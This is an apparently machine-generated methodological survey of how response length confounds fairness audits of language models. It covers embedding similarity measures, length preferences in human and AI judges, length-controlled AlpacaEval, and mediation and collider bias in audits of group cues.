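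In the invented audit, the effect of length could be large enough to matter. DeBERTa's H rose by an average of 0.016 for each doubling of length between 10 and 150 words. If that rate held beyond 150 words, going from 150 to 200 would add about 0.007, nearly as much as the shift that Liu first published. Many encoders also process only the start of a text. Liu and Shu ran DeBERTa on at most 256 tokens, but a 200-word answer has about 280, based on the average of 1.4 tokens per English word in Nguyen and colleagues' answers. The limit would cut off the ends of many of group A's answers and leave nearly all of group B's intact.

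Length can also hide a real difference. As texts grew from 10 to 150 words, the distance from DeBERTa's H to its maximum of 1 shrank from 0.096 to 0.032. If most of H comes from a shared direction, the same difference in content would appear about a third as large in the longer texts. An auditor who found a smaller gap between groups in long answers than in short ones couldn't conclude that the model was fairer when it wrote more.

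The placebo is easy to run on an audit because it only reshuffles embeddings the auditor already has. It needs more care with two groups than with dozens of groups and months. If most answers of around 200 words belong to group A, the random replacements for group A's answers will also come mostly from group A and share its content. The auditor may then attribute a real difference in content to length. Drawing half the replacements from each group helps, provided both groups have answers of each length. The fixed-content simulation avoids this problem because every artificial set comes from the same pool, though a long answer cut off at 150 words isn't quite the same as one the model ended there.

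### The 30-word texts about eight groups

Liu and Shu also searched for studies that measure homogeneity or diversity with embeddings, and rated how exposed 31 of them were to these problems. Fourteen of the studies compared groups or conditions at one time and used sentence encoders or commercial embedding services, and Liu and Shu rated none of these as at risk. They rated Lee and colleagues' study as exposed because its main analysis uses BERT, an older encoder that, like DeBERTa, was not trained for sentence similarity. This rating means the conditions for an artefact are present, but only the study's own data can show whether its result holds.

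Lee and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts in thirteen formats, such as a biography, a funny story or a social media profile. Each text was about a man or a woman who was African, Asian, Hispanic or White American. They collected 500 texts per prompt, 52,000 in all, and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of texts from the same prompt. They said they set the 30-word limit to control length. The texts averaged 26.61 words, with a standard deviation of 2.70.

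They then repeated the analysis with six other encodings, three of them from sentence encoders. The table gives the results for five of the seven encodings, as the number of standard deviations by which texts about each group were more alike than texts about White Americans:

| Encoding | African Americans | Asian Americans | Hispanic Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (main analysis) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
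| RoBERTa | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The last three rows are the sentence encoders, and all-mpnet-base-v2 is the mpnet that was least sensitive to length on Reddit. The racial gap grew under mpnet, but it should have shrunk if BERT's shared direction had produced it.

Length is also an unlikely explanation because the texts varied so little in length. Lee and colleagues report the average length for all texts together, not for each group, so the groups could differ somewhat. But the overall standard deviation was 2.70 words, so the average text about White Americans could differ from the average of the rest by only about six words, even if all the variation in length lay between those two sets. On DeBERTa's average slope, six words would change similarity by roughly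 0.006. The gap of 0.33 standard deviations is a difference in similarity of about 0.01, judging by the spread of ten random pairs that the paper prints. This estimate is rough because it applies DeBERTa's slope to BERT, which may respond more strongly to length in such short texts. Counting the words for each group and running the placebo would give a proper answer.

The gender result is much weaker. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations under BERT. Among Asian Americans and among White Americans, the direction of the gap depended on the sentence encoder. The p-values are unreliable because the analysis treats the 124,750 pairs from each prompt as independent observations, although they come from only 500 texts.

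Shared topics account for part of the racial gap. Hardship and adversity were the main topic in 42% of texts about African Americans, 26% about Asian Americans, 19% about Hispanic Americans and 4% about White Americans. When Lee and colleagues told the model not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity, the gaps were 0.15, 0.16 and 0.30 standard deviations for African, Asian and Hispanic Americans. They also found gaps in stories about chefs preparing a meal for a loved one.

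These topics are mediators, not confounders. If the model gives four in ten African American characters a story of adversity, the audit is meant to detect that kind of uniformity, and removing the topic answers a narrower question.

### Measures that don't need an encoder

Messi Lee, the first author of that study, took up the encoder problem in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). In the paper, GPT-4 completes prompts with a single word or expression, so length can hardly vary. The score is the chance that two random completions for the same group differ. If a model completed a prompt about a group's work with "teacher" 60% of the time and "nurse" 40%, the score would be 1 − 0.6² − 0.4², or 48%.

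Across five studies and 18 cues about a person's situation, the bias varied greatly with the cue and the wording of the prompt. The paper suggests that earlier findings may reflect the encoders rather than the language models. That is possible, but its experiments also used GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 and single words instead of 30-word texts, and either change could have made the bias less stable. The earlier study's results were also consistent across seven encodings, which makes it less likely that one encoder's quirks produced the racial gap, though encoders trained on similar text could share a bias.

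Length is a greater concern when models are compared with people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared answers from people in 16 demographic groups with answers from four models told to answer as members of those groups, and report that the models flatten the groups. The answers were free text, and a model may write far more than a survey participant does. So that the result would not depend on a single measure, the paper used several, including the average cosine distance between embeddings and the trace of their covariance matrix, which adds up the variance in every dimension. If the embeddings have length one, both equal 1 − H, so their agreement isn't independent evidence and length affects them equally. The paper also sorted the answers into categories and counted how many different categories appeared. Length can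 affect this count only through what the answers say.

Measuring similarity by counting shared words avoids the encoder, but length still affects how much two texts overlap. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) uses word overlap to compare AI-generated stories about different nationalities. Even when words that mark a culture were masked, stories about the same nationality were more alike than stories about different ones.

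Numerical answers have no text length to control. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) has models answer survey questions on behalf of individual people. Its main measure is the share of people whose simulated answers are closer to their group's typical answers than their real answers are. A share above 50% counts as stereotyping. The measure applies only where a model picks a value on a scale, so it can't show whether the model's stories or advice treat members of a group as interchangeable.

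## How longer answers sway human and AI judges

Auditors often ask a judge, either a person or another language model, to read two answers to the same request and pick the better or the more biased one. They do this to compare qualities that word counts and embeddings can't measure, such as whether advice is sound or a story relies on a stereotype. If the judge tends to pick the longer answer and one group tends to get longer answers, auditors can find a difference in quality where none exists.

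### From a judge's habit to a gap between groups

Suppose two groups get equally good answers, and a judge picks the longer of any two with probability w. If group A has the longer answer in a share x of the pairs, the judge prefers group A's answer in a share

1/2 + 2(x − 1/2)(w − 1/2)

of them. In the invented audit, where group A's answers average 200 words and group B's 150, group A might have the longer answer in 80% of pairs. A judge that picks the longer answer 74% of the time would then prefer group A's answers in 64% of pairs. If each group had the longer answer equally often, the same judge would favour neither group. When an auditor compares two models with very different verbosity, x can approach 100%, and the more verbose model wins nearly 74% of comparisons on length alone.

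Auditors often show each pair of answers in both orders to cancel a judge's preference for the first or second position. This doesn't cancel a preference for length, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer.

Using human judges doesn't remove the bias toward longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests systems that hold spoken conversations, put the preference for longer responses at 17.3% among AI judges and 12.9% among people. Reliability checks usually compare an AI judge with people, so some of the agreement they find may come from a shared preference for longer answers.

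### OpenAI's audit of user names

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, used this feature to replay the first message of real chats as if the user had a different name. It drew on 1.1 million English prompts from paying users and on public chat collections, and tested six OpenAI models with names associated with two genders and four races.

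The researchers used a language model as the judge. They gave it a request and two responses, and its task was to classify whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. They didn't tell it which name had produced which response. When they had named the groups, the judge had classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the group labels. They also ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

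The score then subtracts the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose a model answers an ambiguous request for "ece" projects with early childhood education half the time and electrical engineering half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of random pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, they get the opposite, so the net score is zero, as it should be.

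The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random prompts. Story writing had the highest rates, averaging above 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every other model averaged below 1% on every task. The judge also rated responses on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and conciseness, and Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in quality between genders or races.

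The researchers checked the judge against crowd workers, using only public chats to protect users' privacy. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with people's for gender stereotypes, but less strongly for racial ones. They also had the judge list features that distinguished the groups' responses, such as simpler language. For some features, the judge reported differences that people didn't see. The results for gender stereotypes are therefore better supported than those for race or style.

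The stereotype score doesn't match responses on length or adjust for it. Subtracting the reversed cases removes chance differences in length, but not consistent ones. If a model wrote shorter answers for women, the judge might count the brevity itself as condescending. Since only the name differed between the prompts, length would then be a mediator, and the score would combine its effect with that of the content.

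A judge's preference for longer answers could also hide a difference in quality. The judge might give a long answer with an error the same overall score as a short, accurate one. Separate ratings for accuracy and conciseness offer some protection, provided neither rating influences the other.

### Testing a judge

*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that judge speech prefer the longer of two answers that people rated as equally good. It used pairs of spoken chatbot answers whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens. Every judge tested showed a statistically significant preference for the longer answers.

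One of these judges, GPT-4o-Audio, still ranked chatbots much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9. Manakul and colleagues explain that ties made up only about 20% of the data and that the preference didn't favour particular chatbots, so x in the formula above was close to one half. An auditor can't rely on that balance if one group's answers are consistently longer. A tie is also only rough evidence of equal quality. People may call a tie when they can't decide, and the longer answer could still be slightly better.

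Another test pads one answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for this, which tells a model to add relevant but redundant sentences and no new information. The padding may still change the answer's quality. Many readers would find the padded copy worse, so a judge that prefers the original may be right.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) starts with pairs in which one answer is known to be better, then makes only the worse one about 50% longer. A judge that switches to the padded answer has clearly made a mistake.

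In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five AI judges compare 50 answers with padded copies about 2.8 times as long, and 25 complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. For the padded pairs, each judge's score was the share in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) favoured padding most, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers (−0.12). On the cut pairs, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including the two that had not favoured padding.

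Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence of a preference for shorter answers. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are much harder to explain by chance.

These tests are easy to score incorrectly. Soumik originally scored the verdicts by position instead of length, although the longer copy came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. The corrected paper still includes an outdated claim that all five judges preferred the shorter copy.

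An auditor who has pairs of answers with known correct verdicts can measure length bias without rewriting the answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines this bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A positive result means the judge favours longer answers.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction for a judge's preference for longer answers was developed for AlpacaEval, which ranks chatbots. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring its answers. Developers could raise this rate just by making their models write longer answers.

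Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

- model term = θ(model) − θ(baseline)
- length term = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)
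- instruction term = (ψ(model) − ψ(baseline)) × γ(instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term captures how good the model is overall. In the length term, φ measures how strongly length sways the judge, and tanh flattens the effect so that a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other terms separately for each model.

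Setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting predictions over the instructions corrects a win rate for length. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its raw win rate is 65%, or 68% if its answers are two standard deviations longer. The corrected win rate is 50% in both cases.

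They tested the correction by asking models for concise or detailed answers. These are some of the published win rates, in percent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
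| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Mixtral's corrected scores hardly depend on the prompt, but Claude 2.1's still differ by 12 points. Some of the remaining difference could reflect quality, since a concise answer may leave out something useful.

The correction also changed the ranking. The June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, and a fine-tuned version of Mistral averaged 2,616. Their raw win rates were 15.8% and 34.9%, but after correction they were almost equal, at 30.2% and 30.0%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, the p-value for that improvement was 0.07, so it might be partly due to chance. Agreement with Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard, because its voters may themselves prefer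 longer answers.

A developer could try to exploit the length correction by cutting answers short wherever a model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

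An auditor could use the same regression with groups in place of models to estimate a direct effect.

### When no answers are as long as the baseline's

AlpacaEval's regression estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This requires some of the model's answers to be near that length, a condition called positivity in causal inference. If the model's answers are always longer, its corrected win rate is an estimate for a length it never writes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, object that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition.

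The regression can't separate quality from length when all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's. Suppose they are always at least two standard deviations longer, and the model wins 73% of comparisons. Because tanh is nearly flat in that range, the length term is almost the same for every answer. The regression could attribute the wins to quality, for a corrected win rate of 73%, or to length, for a corrected win rate of 50%, and both explanations fit the data almost equally well. The penalty on the length coefficient φ favours the first, so the corrected win rate of a model that is always verbose may still include wins due to length.

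D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their own experiments, in which they trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version's answers were on average 1,883 characters longer than the original model's. Its corrected win rate rose by 6.99 points, which they consider disproportionate to its gains on MixEval-Hard, a test whose questions mostly have known answers. But the mismatch isn't large, since those gains were 2.45 points on one edition of the test and 5.05 on another.

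Four of their other training runs lengthened answers even more, and three of these lowered the corrected win rate. The fourth, a better example of the problem, lengthened answers by 10,001 characters and raised the corrected win rate by 1.87 points, although its best result on the first edition of MixEval-Hard was 6.50 points below the original model's. On the second edition, it did slightly better than the original. Extremely long answers evidently don't guarantee a high corrected win rate, but the corrected win rate of a model that produces them deserves little trust.

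D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model for shorter or longer answers until its lengths overlap with the baseline's. This would give the regression the data it lacks, although a model may write differently when asked to be brief. Borisov and colleagues describe another remedy, AdapAlpaca, a 2024 variant of AlpacaEval that avoids extrapolation by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

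The objection matters less for many audits of a single model, because both groups' answers come from the same requests. If answers average 200 words in group A and 150 in group B, with ordinary variation, many of group B's answers would be as long as group A's. But a strict cap on group B's answers could remove this overlap in length. An auditor can check for overlap before fitting the regression by counting how many pairs have nearly equal lengths.

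### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies differ on how much length still sways AI judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect. The researchers had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, and winners were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losers. After the models revised their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer summary won 57% of the time. If the judge in the earlier example favoured longer answers at that lower rate, group A's win rate would fall from 64% to 54%.

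The 74% isn't all bias, because a longer summary can include more of the article. The revisions may also have changed the summaries in other ways. Controlling length also exposed position bias. When forced to choose, the judges picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. An auditor who equalises length therefore still has to have each pair judged in both orders.

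Comparing AI judges' verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers helps separate bias from quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with an average length difference of 91 words within each pair. Ten of the twelve AI judges favoured the longer answer more often than the human annotators did. The strength of the preference varied between languages. This is a particular problem for audits that compare languages, because a judge could give two languages different scores even if the gap in length were the same in both.

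Some judges prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one, but only 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. For example, AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. An audit that used this model as a judge could disadvantage whichever group received fuller answers.

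Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no effect of length in 21 judges, including models released as recently as March 2026. They used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, and correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the judge's verdict. No correlation exceeded 0.011. They recommend putting less emphasis on length bias when validating judges, but caution that they used only one set of instructions and one measure.

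All five of Soumik's judges were also in this study:

| Judge | Preference for padded copies (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two measures don't even rank the judges similarly. The different texts could explain some of this, since chatbot answers differ in many ways besides length, while a padded copy differs from the original mainly in length. But the correlations are suspiciously small. If length had no influence, chance alone would typically move a correlation over 2,391 pairs about 0.02 away from zero, yet 18 of the 21 values are below 0.005. Zarei and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, which had correlations of 0.0103 and 0.0024 here, and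 the correlations for their judges on summaries averaged about 0.25.

A scoring error like Soumik's could produce such small values. Norman and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders. If their software recorded verdicts by position but didn't reverse the difference in length when it swapped the answers, the length effects from the two orders would largely cancel out, however strongly the judge favored longer answers. This is only a guess, but they plan to release every verdict, so other researchers can check.

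For now, the low correlations are a poor reason to skip testing a judge. The direct tests show that some judges strongly favour longer answers, others hardly do, and a few favour shorter ones. An auditor should therefore test the exact judge, instructions and language that the audit will use, ideally by padding a sample of the answers being audited.

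## When a length difference is itself unequal treatment

An auditor should correct for a judge's preference for longer answers if the lengths differ by accident. If the group cue itself makes the model write less, the auditor first has to decide whether to treat the length difference as a confound or as part of the finding.

### Total and direct effects

In an output audit, the auditor decides which cue goes into which prompt, so nothing in the response can have caused the cue. If the settings and requests also match, any difference in length beyond chance must come from the cue. Length is then a mediator, and the cue can affect the outcome by two routes:

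- group cue → response length → number of recommendations
- group cue → number of recommendations

The total effect includes both routes, while the direct effect includes only the second.

Suppose the model in the invented audit gives both groups two recommendations per 100 words, but its answers average 200 words for group A and 150 for group B. Group A then gets four recommendations per answer and group B gets three. The direct effect is zero because the rate is the same, but the total effect is a loss of one recommendation per answer for group B, entirely because its answers are shorter. An auditor who reported only the rate would find no difference, although users in group B get less help.

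*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) defines these quantities following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let Y(cue, length) be the number of recommendations in an answer with a given cue and length, and let L(A) and L(B) be the lengths the model writes under each cue. Averaged over requests,

- total effect = Y(B, L(B)) − Y(A, L(A))
- natural direct effect = Y(B, L(A)) − Y(A, L(A))
- natural indirect effect = Y(B, L(B)) − Y(B, L(A))

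The direct and indirect effects, 0 and −1 in the example, add up to the total effect. The auditor can observe both terms of the total effect but has to estimate Y(B, L(A)), because no single run is guaranteed to produce an answer with group B's cue and the length it would have had under group A's.

The direct effect can also depend on which length the auditor holds fixed. Suppose the model gave group B only one recommendation per 60 words. At 200 words, group B would get 3.33 recommendations to group A's 4, a gap of 0.67. At 150 words, it would get 2.5 to group A's 3, a gap of 0.5. The total effect would be a loss of 1.5 recommendations either way, from group A's 4 at 200 words to group B's 2.5 at 150.

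### How adjusting for length can create a difference

Adjusting for length can also produce a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose half of the requests in the invented audit are simple and half are complex, and the model adds two legal warnings to every complex answer and none to simple ones. Neither the cue nor the length affects the warnings, but the cue for group B shortens every answer by 50 words:

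| Request | Words, group A | Words, group B | Warnings, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Complex | 250 | 200 | 2 |

Groups A and B average 200 and 150 words, as before, and one warning each. The total and direct effects on warnings are both zero. Suppose the auditor compares only answers of 150 to 200 words. In that range, all of group A's answers are to simple requests and all of group B's are to complex ones, so group B seems to get two extra warnings. A regression that adjusts for length also gives the wrong answer, even though it fits the data perfectly. Within each group, answers that are 100 words longer have two more warnings, so the regression predicts one more warning for group B at equal length.

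The auditor assigned the cue evenly across simple and complex requests, but selecting answers of equal length undid that balance. Pearl calls this conditioning on a collider, a variable with two causes. Here the collider is length, which is affected by both the cue and the complexity of the request.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, trace warnings about the problem to at least Rosenbaum's work in 1984. They found it in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. These studies adjusted for a variable that the treatment could have changed, dropped participants based on one, or did both.

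Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated the bias with an experiment on 1,234 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado judge, and a random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The endorsement lowered support for keeping Eid in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. When they adjusted for the distance between each person's own ideology and where that person placed Eid's, the estimate shrank to 0.057 and was no longer significant. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.257 points among people who felt close to Eid and lower it by 0.460 among the rest.

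The endorsement had made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. The comparison was therefore no longer between similar people. Montgomery and colleagues warn that the adjusted figure of 0.057 is a biased estimate of the endorsement's direct effect, and that the bias could go in either direction.

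An auditor can avoid the false result in the table by comparing answers within pairs, because the two versions of a request are equally complex. This works if the length gap varies enough between pairs to separate its influence from the cue's. But pairing can't balance factors that arise while the model writes. For example, whether the model gives a step-by-step plan affects both the length and the content of its answer. Group B's answers that reach 200 words despite the cue may therefore include more plans than group A's answers of the same length.

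Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, found the same mistake in audits of people. In one audit, election officials received emails asking how to vote, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino White name. They answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. Among the replies, the share that were friendly was 3.5 percentage points lower for Latino names, which was not a significant difference. When Coppock counted a missing reply as not friendly, the gap was 6.1 points and significant. The second figure is a total effect, because it includes the friendly replies that people with Latino names never received. Counting recommendations per request also measures a total effect, because a recommendation left out of a shorter answer counts as missing.

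### Writing requests in two registers

The clearest test of whether a model writes less for one group would vary the group cue and leave response length unrestricted. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) came close, using 427 real requests for writing help: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct. GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all from 2023 or 2024, then answered both versions.

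According to the abstract, women-associated language led to shorter responses across all three document types and all four models, but the detailed results show a clear difference in word count only in GPT-4's emails, which were shorter for women-associated requests. Register differed more consistently. In emails and job applications, most of the models answered women-associated requests in shorter words and easier-to-read text. GPT-4's answers were also less formal. The density of polite phrases didn't differ, and neither did a score for how confident the writing sounded.

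Van Koevering and Field then ran a second experiment on GPT-4 that also told the model which name to sign off with. These are its averages for the two registers, combining men's and women's names:

| Document and measure | Women-associated request | Men-associated request | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email: words | 201 | 212 | no |
| Email: letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 | yes |
| Email: reading ease | 53.0 | 51.4 | yes |
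| Email: type-token ratio | 0.650 | 0.625 | yes |
| Job application: words | 284 | 284 | no |
| Job application: letters per word | 5.27 | 5.41 | yes |
| Job application: reading ease | 34.3 | 30.7 | yes |
| Job application: type-token ratio | 0.575 | 0.580 | no |

The 11-word gap in emails may have lost its significance because of the test. The first experiment compared the two answers to each request, while this one used a less sensitive test that ignores the pairing. The job applications are more informative about the direct effect because they averaged 284 words in both registers, so a difference in average length can't explain why one set was easier to read.

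GPT-4's emails for women-associated requests had a higher type-token ratio, but they were also shorter, and the ratio falls as texts get longer. Van Koevering and Field treat a higher ratio as a sign of more sophisticated writing, which would mean GPT-4 used a richer vocabulary for these requests, the opposite of its other results. But with the Heaps' law exponent of 0.7 from the earlier example, emails 5.1% shorter should contain 3.6% fewer different words, as these did (119.8 against 124.3).

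Length explains less of the rise in the average ratio, which was 4% higher, because the same exponent predicts a rise of only 1.6%. A few very short replies could account for the rest, since they have high ratios and pull up the average. The exponent is also an assumption, and a proper check would measure the ratio in every email over windows of equal size. For now, the higher ratio is poor evidence of a richer vocabulary. In the job applications, where length didn't differ, the ratio hardly differed either.

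### Mirroring, carry-over and names

A model might mirror the style of the request. To test this, Van Koevering and Field predicted each feature of GPT-4's answers from the same feature of the request. The request explained at most 34% of the variation, and usually much less, so they conclude that mirroring can't account for the differences. That conclusion is too strong because a gap of half a standard deviation between two equal-sized groups accounts for only about 6% of the total variation, so even a weak relationship could explain the whole gap. A better test would put the register and the other features of the request into one regression, as Tonneau and colleagues did in an analysis of African American English.

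Mirroring of request length is unlikely to explain the shorter emails, though. Longer requests got shorter answers in all three document types, and the published examples of women-associated requests are mostly longer than their counterparts because hedging adds words. The longer requests may therefore have led to the shorter emails.

They also ran a mediation analysis to see whether hedges and similar features carried over into the answers and made them simpler. Some did carry over. GPT-4's emails contained an average of 1.52 hedges for women-associated requests and 1.01 for the others. These appear to be raw counts, which are normally higher in longer texts. The emails for women-associated requests were shorter but had more hedges, so length can't explain the difference.

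The carried-over features accounted for only part of the differences, and only for a few measures. They explained the most variation in email word count, at 34%, but part of that relationship probably reflects the effect of length on hedges and adjectives. The analysis also conditions on features of the answer, so it is open to the bias that Montgomery and colleagues describe.

The gender of the sign-off name had no significant effect on any measure in any document type. Average scores for word choice and reading ease barely changed with the name, which is good evidence that names matter less than register for those measures. The evidence is weaker for length. When the request used women-associated language, GPT-4's emails averaged 193 words with a woman's name and 210 with a man's, a larger gap than between registers. The difference could easily be chance, but the data don't rule out an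 effect of that size.

The rewritten requests are a more serious limitation. People rated the women-associated versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism, against 4.33 for the men-associated ones and 4.37 for real requests, so the models may have been reacting partly to odd prompts. The rewriting also sometimes changed what the user wanted. When one person asked for help writing to a professor about a grade, the women-associated version became a request to "guide me on how to write" the email, while the other begins "I need to email my professor". A model that gives advice in the first case and a finished email in the second has done what each user asked. Most raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests kept the original task, but small changes like these could still matter when the differences in the answers are also small.

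### Names in nearly a million summaries

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had far more data on names. They built 1,073 synthetic résumés, matched them to real job postings, and asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-9B and Qwen2.5-32B to summarise each applicant in four sentences. Every résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four races. After removing incomplete sets and summaries in the wrong format, they had 928,568 summaries.

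The names had a statistically significant effect on summary length in all four models. The largest gap between any two groups was 0.23 tokens for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, 0.32 for Llama and 0.71 for Qwen, whose summaries averaged 101.6 tokens. For single sentences, no gap exceeded 0.34 tokens. Tokens here are roughly words and punctuation marks, so even Qwen's gap is less than one word per summary. With so many summaries, a test can detect a difference far too small to matter to an applicant.

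The length gap is only 0.7%, so length can mediate very little, and the total and direct effects are practically the same in this audit. But the prompt fixed the format at four sentences, so the result can't show whether the models would write shorter summaries for some names if the prompt left the format open.

Nghiem and colleagues found differences only in the fourth sentence, which assessed how well the applicant fitted the job. They scored its "agency", or how far it presented the applicant as acting on their own initiative. Llama's sentence about one chief executive candidate scored 0.08 under an Asian woman's name and 0.90 under a Black man's. Such large differences went in both directions about equally often, so the group averages hardly differed.

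To judge whether the names were responsible, Nghiem and colleagues compared these differences with those between two runs under the same name. Large differences were up to 1.93 times as common between names as between repeated runs for Gemma, 1.76 for Llama, 1.51 for Qwen and only 1.06 for GPT-4o-mini. Race or gender may not explain all of the excess. The models ran with almost no randomness, so changing any word in the prompt could have altered the output more than a repeat did. Large differences were also more common between names from different races than between names from the same race, which Nghiem and colleagues take as a sign that demographics matter. But names from the same race also shared a surname, so those prompts differed by fewer words.

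The unstable wording affected hiring scores in a way that an audit of average length would have missed. When GPT-4o-mini judged applicants from only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summary, its scores for the same applicant differed by at least two points out of ten across the eight names in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it read the résumé and 5.9% when it read the full summary.

Names hardly changed response length in this study, and sign-off names had no significant effect on length in Van Koevering and Field's study. The effect of register on GPT-4's emails is therefore the main evidence here that a cue can change how much a model writes, but it comes from one older model and partly unnatural requests.

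### Report the difference or adjust for it

Abeliuk and colleagues treat response length as an outcome, alongside others such as hedging, sentiment and helpfulness. This shows what users in each group receive. It needs no assumption about what else affects length, because the auditor compares the responses to each group's cue without adjustment.

Researchers also treat length as an outcome when they study letters of recommendation. In *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants*, letters averaged 518 words for men and 492 for women. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* found that letters for master's programmes in computing were 4% longer for women, and it cites earlier work in which longer letters were more favourable. Neither gap isolates the effect of gender, because these were real applicants whose records differed. The men applying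 in surgery, for example, had higher exam scores.

Length is still an imperfect measure of help. If the 50 words missing from group B's answers were a stock disclaimer, its users might be better off without them. An auditor who reports a gap in length should therefore also count useful content, such as recommendations or correct facts, per answer rather than per word.

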